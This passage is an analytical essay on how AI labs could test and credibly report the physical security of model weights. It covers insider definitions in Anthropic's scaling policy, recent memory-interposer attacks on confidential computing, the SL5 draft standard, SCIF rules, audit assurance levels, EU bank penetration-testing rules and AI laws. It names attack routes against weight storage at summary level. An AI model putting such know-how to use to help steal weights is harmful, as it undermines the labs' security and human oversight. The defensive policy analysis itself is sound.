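Oliver Habryka, who wrote the critical post about Anthropic's commitments, noticed that they cover corporate espionage teams. He thought few companies had a stronger motive to copy Claude than Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which host it. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team could walk up to the machines, adjust the access logs and take the weights without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He did not think a theft was likely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

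One Anthropic employee replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it does everywhere else. Another replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, excluded sophisticated insiders and defined them by their access to systems that process the weights. The second employee counted people at cloud companies as such insiders, and added that the main worry at this level of AI capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, not rival executives.

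Both readings have some support. Habryka said everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean the company's own people, and it sounds odd to call a competitor's executive an insider. But the policy's wording fits the wider reading, because a cloud company's managers can plainly access machines that process the weights.

The Anthropic employee then explained that they had been thinking of people with permission to see the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. That definition of an insider helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because it makes a technician who can open the server but may not see the weights an outsider, so the promise to stop corporate spies applies to that technician again. The employee guessed that such a technician would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was not confident.

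| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Must Anthropic stop a cloud technician who may not see the weights? | What a test would have to try |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff who can reach the systems | Yes | A technician with a genuine badge, working at the rack |
| Anyone with permission to see the weights | Yes | The same |
| Anyone who can reach the systems | No | A stranger getting into the hall |

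The number of people the promise leaves out also depends on the definition. Habryka had expected it to exclude 50 to 100 people, and thought the widest reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. If each excluded person independently has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is about 10 per cent with 100 such people and 86 per cent with 2,000.

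To test the promise as Habryka reads it, the cloud company would have to give a tester a technician's badge and a work order, then see whether anyone questioned what the tester did at the rack. A lab cannot order that test without the company's consent. Even with consent, nobody could test the scenario that worried Habryka most, in which an executive tells staff to help with a theft. A lawful test also needs an executive's approval, so staff who helped the testers would be obeying a legitimate order, and the result would not show whether they would have obeyed a criminal one.

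Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that, for models like those that first required ASL-3, developers make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" would not become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. An intrusion test can address a claim of that scope fairly well. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the policy recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access, including the developer's own chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats, so a developer's security argument might one day not need to address cloud companies.

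### Confidential computing and the locked door

One answer to Habryka is to build servers whose data the operator cannot read. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can reach customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. On this view, someone can stand next to a server without having access to its data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections.

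Confidential computing has a similar aim. The processor keeps a customer's data encrypted in the server's memory, so that even a dishonest administrator sees only scrambled data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. In principle, a lab could rent machines from a company it didn't trust, check the attestation, and only then send the weights.

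In autumn 2025, university researchers defeated these protections three times with cheap equipment, each time placing a small device between a server's memory and its main board. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to teams at KU Leuven and Birmingham. KU Leuven says its device cost less than 50 euros. The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the current type of memory and defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD, with parts that cost under $1,000 according to SecurityWeek (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers also used what they extracted to get around Nvidia's protections for AI chips.

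To carry out TEE.fail, an attacker needs the device and must also have taken control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security. A cloud company's own staff could probably do that more easily than a burglar could. The attacks target encryption built into particular processors, so they do not by themselves show that a design like Nitro fails.

In a short announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Keysight observes that the threat models for confidential computing, the lists of attacks it is supposed to withstand, have always excluded physical ones. That is reasonable for a chip maker, which cannot control who opens the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a partial remedy, traces the weakness to the way current processors encrypt memory and concludes that fixing it requires changes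 to the hardware, so a software update is not enough. It also notes that the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself, which makes servers in closely guarded data centres harder to attack.

A lab that relies on confidential computing therefore still relies on guards and locks. Its claims about confidential computing and physical security can easily end up in different documents, with nobody responsible for checking that they fit together. NIST's draft on AI data centres, which leaves out buildings and staff, discusses confidential computing as a way to improve security, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

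An intrusion test can help with the half of the claim that concerns the building. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. In the three-barrier example, adding three minutes to the end of the path would give the guards time to act on the third sensor's alarm as well, which helps against burglars. But a technician with a valid badge sets off none of the three sensors, so the guards' response time doesn't matter, and the outcome depends on whether anyone watches what technicians do inside the rack.

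The lab can test whether the attack works by trying such a device on a spare server of the same model in its own workshop, without attaching one to a live server. It can use the data centre visit only to find out who could have reached the live server.

### What a state can do and a tester cannot

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable for AI labs by 2028 or 2029, has tried to define the state attacker more precisely than RAND did. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A thousand people work about 220,000 person-days a year, compared with 30 in total for three testers on a two-week contract.

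More money for testers would narrow that gap, but no budget would let them imitate everything a state can do. A state can place somebody in a junior job and wait three years for a promotion. If testers did the same, the company would have changed so much by the time they reported that their findings would be out of date.

States also recruit people who already work at the target. A tester could offer employees a fake bribe, though this would somewhat reduce their trust in the lab. But an employee who refuses $5,000 from a stranger might act differently if somebody threatened their parent in another country, and no lab could ethically stage that threat.

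Hardware may arrive already compromised. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it. Guards would be right to admit this equipment as a valid delivery, so testing whether they stop intruders would not reveal the tampering.

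Other attackers can steal secrets without entering the building. By measuring a computer's faint electromagnetic signals or changes in its power use, they can sometimes infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and that it is hard for independent researchers to study because the designs are not public. An intrusion test doesn't measure this weakness, because the attacker never tries to get in.

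Finally, a government can send soldiers to a data centre in its own country. Nuclear plants test their guards with mock armed attacks, but private guards at a data centre are unlikely to fight that country's army. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable. A lab could still rehearse part of its response. If it encrypts the stored weights, it can time how long staff take to destroy the keys after an alarm and compare this with how long the doors would hold.

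RAND did not define its security levels by what testers could imitate, so the boundaries in this table are a matter of judgement:

| Level | What an intrusion test can imitate | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's whole attempt | Little of importance |
| SL2 | Most of a professional's burglary or deception | Anything that takes longer than the contract |
| SL3 | Burglary, pretexts, and an insider with ordinary access | Real bribes, threats and armed raids |
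| SL4 | Single steps, such as leaving a dummy device in an office | Long infiltration, secret techniques, tampered deliveries |
| SL5 | A few of the simplest steps | Nearly everything else |

The table fits the levels that labs were probably at when they were last publicly estimated. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and others much lower (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). No lab had published its level. If her guess was right, an intrusion test would have covered much of what most labs could honestly claim at the time, though it covers less as claims become more ambitious.

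Such a test can still refute a claim of state-level security, though it could never confirm one. If a three-person team with a clipboard can reach the server hall, so can a state. Suppose that the earlier site, with its 30 per cent chance of being weak against the attackers that testers imitate, is one of many, that one in five of the strong sites could also withstand a state, and that testers are equally likely to get into any strong site. Before the test, the chance that this site could withstand a state is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent. If the testers get in, the chance that the site is strong falls to 25 per cent, and the chance that it could withstand a state falls to 5 per cent. If they fail, those chances rise to 87.5 and 17.5 per cent, so a lab that cited the failed intrusion as evidence of state-level security would be relying on a gain of 3.5 percentage points.

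### Rules borrowed from classified buildings

US intelligence agencies, which expect foreign states to attack them, keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). They depend heavily on building each of these rooms to a detailed specification and having an official approve it, a step called accreditation. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), the rules cover design, construction, physical security and accreditation, and one of their purposes is to let the 17 parts of the US intelligence community recognise one another's rooms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the building rules in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

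Thiergart and colleagues borrow from these rules in version 0.1 of their draft, which the task force released in March 2026. They adapt NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They acknowledge security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but say this does not imply endorsement. Every system with network access to the protected models would have to sit inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. The draft prohibits all wireless devices, and it prohibits windows except where safety codes require them. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that let in one person at a time. Two people with the highest level of vetting would always have to be present, and one of them would have to escort everybody else.

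Testers could check several of these rules by seeing whether the interlocking doors stop somebody who follows an employee in, whether an escort ever leaves a visitor alone, and how quickly guards respond to an alarm. The draft adopts a five-minute limit for that response where sensitive material is in the open, and a fifteen-minute limit where staff have locked it in approved containers. Servers can't run a model while locked in such a container, so a hall of working servers should presumably meet the five-minute limit. In the three-barrier example, guards who took fifteen minutes would arrive too late.

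Much of the rest can't be tested by breaking in. The racks that hold the weights would need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. An engineer with the right instruments can measure that in an afternoon, but an intrusion tester could spend all night beside the rack without learning whether the shielding worked.

An inspector can also see a building before it is finished. SCIF builders follow a construction security plan, which SAME describes as the roadmap for protecting the room while it is being built. A spy's best chance to hide a microphone in a wall is before the plaster goes on, and by the time a lab hires testers, nobody can see inside the wall. So a lab that skips inspection during construction can't make up for it with a better test later.

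Accreditation has its own weak point, which is the person who signs. A government official signs for classified rooms, but under the draft the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would sign. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The doubt is justified, since at Y-12 several layers of favourable reports all rested on the contractors' opinions of themselves. The draft doesn't require physical intrusion tests, perhaps because a lab can arrange one in weeks. A later version could usefully require one, because a lab would find it hard to defend its self-certification if an outside team got past the interlocking doors.

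The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the walls are already built. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the default path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

### Evidence for what a test misses

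A design review, in which engineers examine plans and calculations instead of the finished site, suits claims that follow from arithmetic. The SL5 draft would limit how fast data can physically leave the machines that hold the weights. IAPS puts the weights of frontier models at the terabyte scale. If a lab capped the outgoing connection at one megabit per second, one terabyte would take about 93 days to copy out, however skilled the thief. A reviewer who confirms the cap has learned more about theft over that connection than testers could by trying and failing to steal a file.

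The same cap does not protect small secrets. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that the ideas behind a model can amount to a couple of lines of code, which an intruder could memorise. The cap also doesn't apply to a disk in somebody's bag, and the draft allows staff to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. An intrusion test is a good way to find out whether anyone checks the bags.

Engineers can go further and prove mathematically that a design has a given property. Such a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, not just the few that testers have time for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models, with strict separation between systems, one-way data links, and proofs for the most critical parts. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but the new report argues that such sites can be built today with proven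 technology. It acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most uses. A proof also assumes that the builders followed the design, which someone has to check by inspecting the site.

Hardware inspection can detect tampered components. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests on critical parts, before first use and periodically afterwards. Labs cannot take apart every chip, and sampling is much better at catching widespread tampering than a careful spy who alters only a few chips. If an attacker altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, an inspector who examined 1,000 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any. If the attacker altered 1,000, the inspector would almost certainly find several.

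For recruited staff, the closest evidence is the lab's vetting records. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by how close they come to the models. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's, and the lab repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 in the highest. The draft acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need the government's help. Thiergart had earlier argued that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many non-US citizens.

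Vetting covers a person's past, but a spy service may approach them the month after the screening. So the number of people who can access the weights is at least as informative as the quality of their background checks. A lab could publish that number, and the share of those people whose screening is up to date, without naming anyone. It should count the cloud companies' staff too, or explain why it doesn't.

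Finding hidden listening devices requires counter-surveillance sweeps, in which specialists search rooms with detection equipment. In October 2024, Anthropic listed regular sweeps among its planned ASL-3 safeguards, along with extra ones after particular threats or incidents. A sweep that finds nothing is as ambiguous as a failed break-in, because the room may be clean or the specialists may have missed something. Testers can help by hiding ten dummy transmitters around an office before the specialists arrive. If the specialists find nine, a clean report from the same team deserves some trust, but if they find only two, the lab should hire a different team to sweep again.

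## How could results count for people who cannot read the report?

A lab can't safely publish a full report on an intrusion test until it has repaired every fault, because a thief could use the details. But if the lab publishes only the word "passed", outsiders don't learn which building the testers tried to enter, how hard they tried or what would have counted as a failure.

Investors who never see a company's invoices rely on an auditor, who examines a sample of them and signs a short opinion in standard wording. Intrusion tests would similarly need someone independent to read the full report and vouch for a public summary of it.

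### A scale for audits of AI labs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for doing this with AI companies. They want outside auditors to check labs' safety and security claims using non-public information, such as internal documents and interviews with staff. They argue that publishing more cannot replace such audits, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could win business from such audits, but they are frank about how little current evaluations prove.

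The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit supports, not how secure the lab is. An AAL-3 audit could therefore conclude with high confidence that a lab's security is very poor.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could catch | Ready (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | One AI system and a limited set of internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
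| AAL-2 | Months | Internal records, and staff in several departments | Negligence and basic security failures | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus buildings at short notice | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. Their dates for both levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

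Information security, including the theft of model weights, is one of four kinds of risk that they want audits to cover. They warn that a company can protect its public product well but leave its weight storage comparatively exposed, so an auditor who examined only the product would get the wrong impression. They also mention that physical access to a lab's computing hardware could be the weak point. One of their examples of a small act with large consequences is somebody carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

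However, Brundage and colleagues don't assign intrusion tests to any level. They mention visits to buildings only at AAL-4, where auditors would make regular unannounced inspections. An inspector who shows identification at the gate may find an unlocked cage or a missing guard, but won't learn how the guards treat a stranger with a false story. They come closer to requiring intrusion tests in an appendix on penetration testing, where they conclude that active attacks should be central to any audit of security risks.

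The definition of AAL-2 requires auditors to base their conclusions on direct evidence, not on what the company tells them. If a lab claims that strangers can't reach its research floor, the most direct evidence is an attempt to reach it. An AAL-2 opinion on that claim should therefore require an intrusion test, while an AAL-1 auditor might only repeat the lab's statement that it runs them. It would be odd to reserve physical tests for AAL-4, because that level depends on technology that nobody has finished building, and companies have hired people to break into their offices for many years.

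Brundage and colleagues propose that the lab's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. For the public, the lab would publish a summary of the report's scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already done something similar for a report on model safety. It read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

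### Who should choose the testers?

A lab that hires its own testers can choose not to rehire them. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they consider this rule insufficient because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

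Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms should not sell consulting to the labs they audit, and should avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, though this may be too strict in an industry with so few clients. They also propose that lead auditors should hold no shares in the lab, and that people should wait for a period before moving between labs and audit firms. They would also like to find other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026 but did not recommend a particular model.

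The conflict of interest is probably worse for intrusion tests than for ordinary audits. A reviewer can find the gap in the file if an auditor skips the badge records, but if a tester turns back as soon as a receptionist asks a polite question, the report looks like a success for the receptionist. The NRC dealt with this at nuclear plants by having special operations troops evaluate the mock attackers.

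Under the proposal, a lead auditor coordinates an audit's specialists and is responsible for the whole audit. A lab may hire penetration testers separately, but the lead auditor must see their findings and check for gaps. Brundage and colleagues call for several independently selected teams only at AAL-4. It would be better for the lead auditor to choose the intrusion testers at every level that includes a test. The lab could object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as a past job with a rival, and could pay the fee before the test starts. These arrangements cost almost nothing and don't depend on new technology.

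### How regulators test banks

For more than a decade, financial regulators have supervised threat-led penetration tests, in which testers use intelligence about real criminals or spies to attack a firm's working systems as those attackers would. The UK's programme, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU then made such tests compulsory for its most important financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which follows TIBER-EU's method.

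These tests mainly concern computer systems, where the targets are. But the EU requires the testing team to have skills in physical penetration and social engineering, and the intelligence report must cover ways into the firm's premises where relevant, so breaking into a building is one possible way to reach a target.

The regulator decides which firms must take part and tells each one when to start. From then on, only a small control team at the firm, its top management, the intelligence provider, the testers and the regulator may know about the test, and they use a code name where possible. The staff who defend the firm aren't told, because the European Commission wants them to be no more alert than usual. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. These rules address the problem at Y-12, where guards had watched simulations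 of the attacks a day before the exercise.

The firm chooses the testers, but the regulator can stop it from hiring any who don't meet the requirements. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The firm may use its own staff as testers if the regulator approves, but must use outside testers for at least every third test. The intelligence provider is always external and proposes scenarios based on attackers who might target the firm. The firm picks at least three of these scenarios with advice from the regulator, who must also approve the plan of attack.

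The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, compared with one or two weeks for typical commercial tests of computer networks. The testers report their progress to the regulator every week. If they get stuck, the control team may give them what the rules call a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later defences. The final report must list every leg-up. Physical intrusion testers could likewise ask the lab to let them past a locked door after a failed attempt, as long as they recorded the failure.

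After the attack, the testers and the defenders each write a report and replay what happened together. The regulator receives both reports and a summary of which targets the testers reached, whether the defenders noticed and what caused the failures. It also receives a plan that names the people responsible for each repair. The regulator can ask for versions of the reports without sensitive information, so that the details could leak from fewer places.

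A single test could take more than a year, from the regulator's first notice to the repair plan, if the firm used the full six months allowed for defining the scope and intelligence work took the usual four weeks. Firms must repeat the test at least every three years, according to the text of the law in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, although regulators can ask for more or fewer tests. That interval would be far too long for an AI lab whose staff might double in a year.

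### A certificate without a result

At the end, the regulator gives the firm an attestation confirming that "the test was performed in accordance with the requirements", so that regulators in different countries can recognise one another's tests. Cyberday's *Article 26* reproduces this wording.

The European Commission lists what an attestation must contain: the dates, the business functions tested and any left out, the other firms and suppliers involved, whether the firm used its own staff as testers, the length of the attack phase, and the documents that the regulator examined. The list does not include the test's result. A bank whose testers reached every target could therefore receive the same attestation as a bank whose testers reached none.

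This works for regulators because they can see more than the attestation. When a bank operates in several EU countries, regulators in the other countries can observe the test or assign somebody to take part in it. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings and the repair plan as well as the attestation. With the attestation they don't have to repeat the test, and from the other documents they can learn how it went. From the attestation alone, a member of the public would learn that a serious test had taken place, which is more than most AI labs can show for their buildings, but not whether the bank was secure.

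The UK regulators publish combined findings instead. According to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*, they shared CBEST results only with participating firms before releasing the 2023 findings more widely.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests. The testers found unpatched computers, weak passwords, passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and monitoring too poor to spot an attack early. Some staff fell for deceptive messages. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, the same weakness a tester exploits at a reception desk. The Bank counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, but does not say how many tactics failed or how many firms lost control of the systems the testers were after. None of the report's five areas of findings concerns buildings.

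The main criticism is that the same weaknesses keep turning up after ten years of testing. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that Britain's most critical financial institutions still have trouble with basic security despite these rigorous tests, though it also says that the assessments US banks undergo "pale in comparison". The findings don't prove that CBEST has failed, because the firms tested may differ from year to year and attackers' methods improve. But the Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and it wants firms to check that each repair works and has reduced their exposure.

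Combined findings would also work poorly for AI labs. When a report covers 13 unnamed firms in a large financial sector, readers can't easily tell which firm kept its passwords in a spreadsheet. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, so a combined report would either reveal which ones had failed or be too vague to use, and outsiders need a separate statement from each lab.

The EU's approach to shared suppliers would be easier to apply to AI labs. Financial firms that depend on the same technology company can join a pooled test, and at least one scenario must include that company's systems. If three AI labs rent space from the same cloud company, they could ask for one supervised intrusion test of its data centres and share the result. The cloud company would undergo one test instead of three, which answers part of its objection to customers sending their own testers.

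### What AI laws require

No AI regulator has the powers over tests of labs' buildings that EU financial regulators have over tests of banks. The closest legal requirements are two American state laws and an EU code of practice. Brundage and colleagues rate all three as fully covering information security, but that does not mean they require anyone to test it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from theft, and how the developer uses outsiders to assess risks. The law does not mention physical intrusion tests. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

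SB 53 could still matter for these tests because it bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a lab's framework says that outside testers try to enter its offices every year, the lab takes a legal risk by skipping a year. A lab can avoid that risk by promising nothing, which may be one reason published frameworks are vague. The law also allows a lab to redact details to protect its security, but the lab is expected to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

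The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to the subject, calling for a safety protocol that described physical as well as technical protections against unauthorised access. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that made it more like California's law. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, does not require intrusion tests either. The state is placing the office that will oversee it inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to run penetration tests on their computer systems every year. The office's staff will therefore know what a useful test report looks like, even though the act doesn't let them demand one for a lab's offices. The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws, so both acts could change.

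The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Signing is voluntary and gives companies an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading American labs have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models must set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders. The code's security appendix covers limits on who may enter data centres, inspections for unauthorised people and devices, independent security reviews, and red-teaming of both physical and network access.

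Of the three, only the code mentions testing physical access, but a signatory can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, and can judge for itself how much red-teaming the risk requires. Signatories send their safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries at most. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, but of the AI models, not the buildings, and Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluations depend on the company finding qualified assessors. The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers in August 2026. Its staff could now reasonably ask each signatory when somebody last tried to walk into a building that holds its model weights, and what happened.

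### A public statement that would mean something

"Independently penetration tested" is a common phrase on companies' security pages. It could truthfully describe a lab whose guards stopped every intruder, a lab whose testers got in on all eight attempts, or a lab that paid someone to scan its website. If weak labs can use the phrase as easily as strong ones, it should not change anyone's opinion of a lab.

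Here is what the invented lab from earlier sections, which rents a floor of a shared office building, could publish instead.

| Item | Invented statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outsider cannot reach a researcher's desk and leave without anybody stopping them |
| Attacker imitated | A corporate spy with a month to prepare: three experienced testers with floor plans but no badge |
| Site | One research office, drawn at random by the auditor from the lab's four |
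| Dates | 5 to 30 October 2026 |
| Attempts | Eight, by four routes, five of them in office hours and three at night |
| Notice given | Three managers knew. Staff had received a general notice in March. Guards had no warning |
| Exclusions | The landlord's lobby, cloud companies' data centres, forced doors, bribes, threats and posing as police |
| Outcome | The testers reached a desk twice. Staff or guards stopped the other six attempts |
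| Repairs retested | The lab repaired both faults. The testers then tried each of the two routes three more times and failed |
| Expiry | 31 October 2027, or sooner if the lab moves, changes its guard company or grows by half |
| Who vouches for it | A named auditor, who chose the testers, read the full report and does no other work for the lab |

Two successful intrusions in eight attempts is a poor result for a lab that claims to keep spies away from its researchers' desks. If every attempt had the same chance, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent, so the result refutes the claim as the lab worded it but gives only a rough idea of how easy the office was to enter. The three failed retests are weaker evidence than they look, because a route that still works more than half the time could fail three times in a row. The auditor should therefore also check the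 repairs, which is easier for a new lock than for a promise to retrain the receptionists.

The exclusions matter as much as the outcome. The testers never entered a data centre, so the statement contains no evidence about whether a burglar could reach the machines that hold the weights. If the lab's marketing department shortened the statement to "intrusion tested by independent experts", readers might easily think the tests covered data centres. The auditor should therefore have the right to object publicly to misleading summaries.

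Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold, which gives results an expiry date. Outsiders can often observe the conditions in the table, such as whether a lab has moved to a new office.

Publishing a result like this makes the honest lab look worse than one that publishes nothing. Journalists would write about the two successful entries, and a rival with a weaker front desk would stay out of the news. The best remedy is for large customers, insurers or regulators to ask every lab for the same items, so that a missing answer is as visible as a bad one. Financial auditors already have a rule for a similar situation. If a client won't let them see what they need, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and everybody can see that they did.

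### Cost, scarce testers and staged passes

Labs have several reasonable objections, and cost is the easiest to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Intrusion tests are a small part of that. The Iowa courts' contract for three buildings cost $75,000. Three testers working for the twelve weeks that EU bank rules require would cost $360,000 if each charged $2,000 a day. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Cost is a stronger objection for start-ups, and Brundage and colleagues accept that paying for even a basic audit might lead some of them to give up on launching a product. A rule could therefore reasonably begin with labs whose weights would be worth stealing.

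A shortage of testers is a more serious problem. Under the EU's rules, a bank that can't find testers who meet all the requirements may, in exceptional circumstances, hire others if it records how it has dealt with the extra risk. The number of testers AI labs would need looks manageable. If ten labs each needed three testers for twelve weeks every year, that would be 360 weeks of work, or about eight people working full time. But these people would have to be good enough to imitate a professional spy and trustworthy enough to see a lab's floor plans, and banks want to hire them too. Brundage and colleagues warn that if demand for audits grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, quality will suffer. Poor quality is hard to spot in an intrusion test because weak testers find fewer ways in, which makes the lab look more secure, so the public statement should describe the testers'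 experience.

A lab could also stage a pass. It might warn the guards, as managers at Y-12 allegedly did, or hire several teams and publish only the most favourable result. The second method can work without anybody lying. In the earlier example, testers get into 70 per cent of weak sites, and one failed attempt lowered the suspicion that a site is weak from 30 per cent to 12.5. But if the lab secretly commissions five independent tests and publishes one in which the testers failed to get in, a weak site has an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one such result. The observer's suspicion should then fall only to about 26 per cent.

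Scientists counter selective publication with pre-registration, which means recording what they plan to do before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. A lab could tell its auditor about every intrusion test before the test begins, and the auditor could publish the number of tests each year next to the results. The lab could still rehearse in secret, but every tester and manager involved would have to stay silent, and a false count would expose the lab to legal action. Secret rehearsals would do no harm if they led to real repairs.

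The remaining objection is that the testing process could help attackers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that Google supported, list seven security risks that arise when labs give outside evaluators access to their AI models. Several also apply to intrusion testers. Somebody could steal a tester's laptop with the floor plans on it. A badge that the lab issued for an assumed-entry test might still work a month later, which resembles the risk that Hurel and colleagues call access persistence. They recommend precautions such as giving evaluators only the access they need and setting a time limit on it. Under the EU's rules for banks, testers also clean up at the end by removing anything they planted, securely deleting passwords and telling the firm which accounts they compromised.

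Publishing the statement carries a smaller risk, because it doesn't reveal the routes and the lab can wait to publish it until the testers have checked the repairs. A thief would learn from the exclusions that nobody had tested the lobby, but a competent thief would look at the lobby anyway. If a fault takes a year to repair, for example because the landlord has to replace the doors, the lab has a good reason to hold back the result. The auditor can then announce that a test took place, that the statement is delayed for security reasons, and when it will appear.
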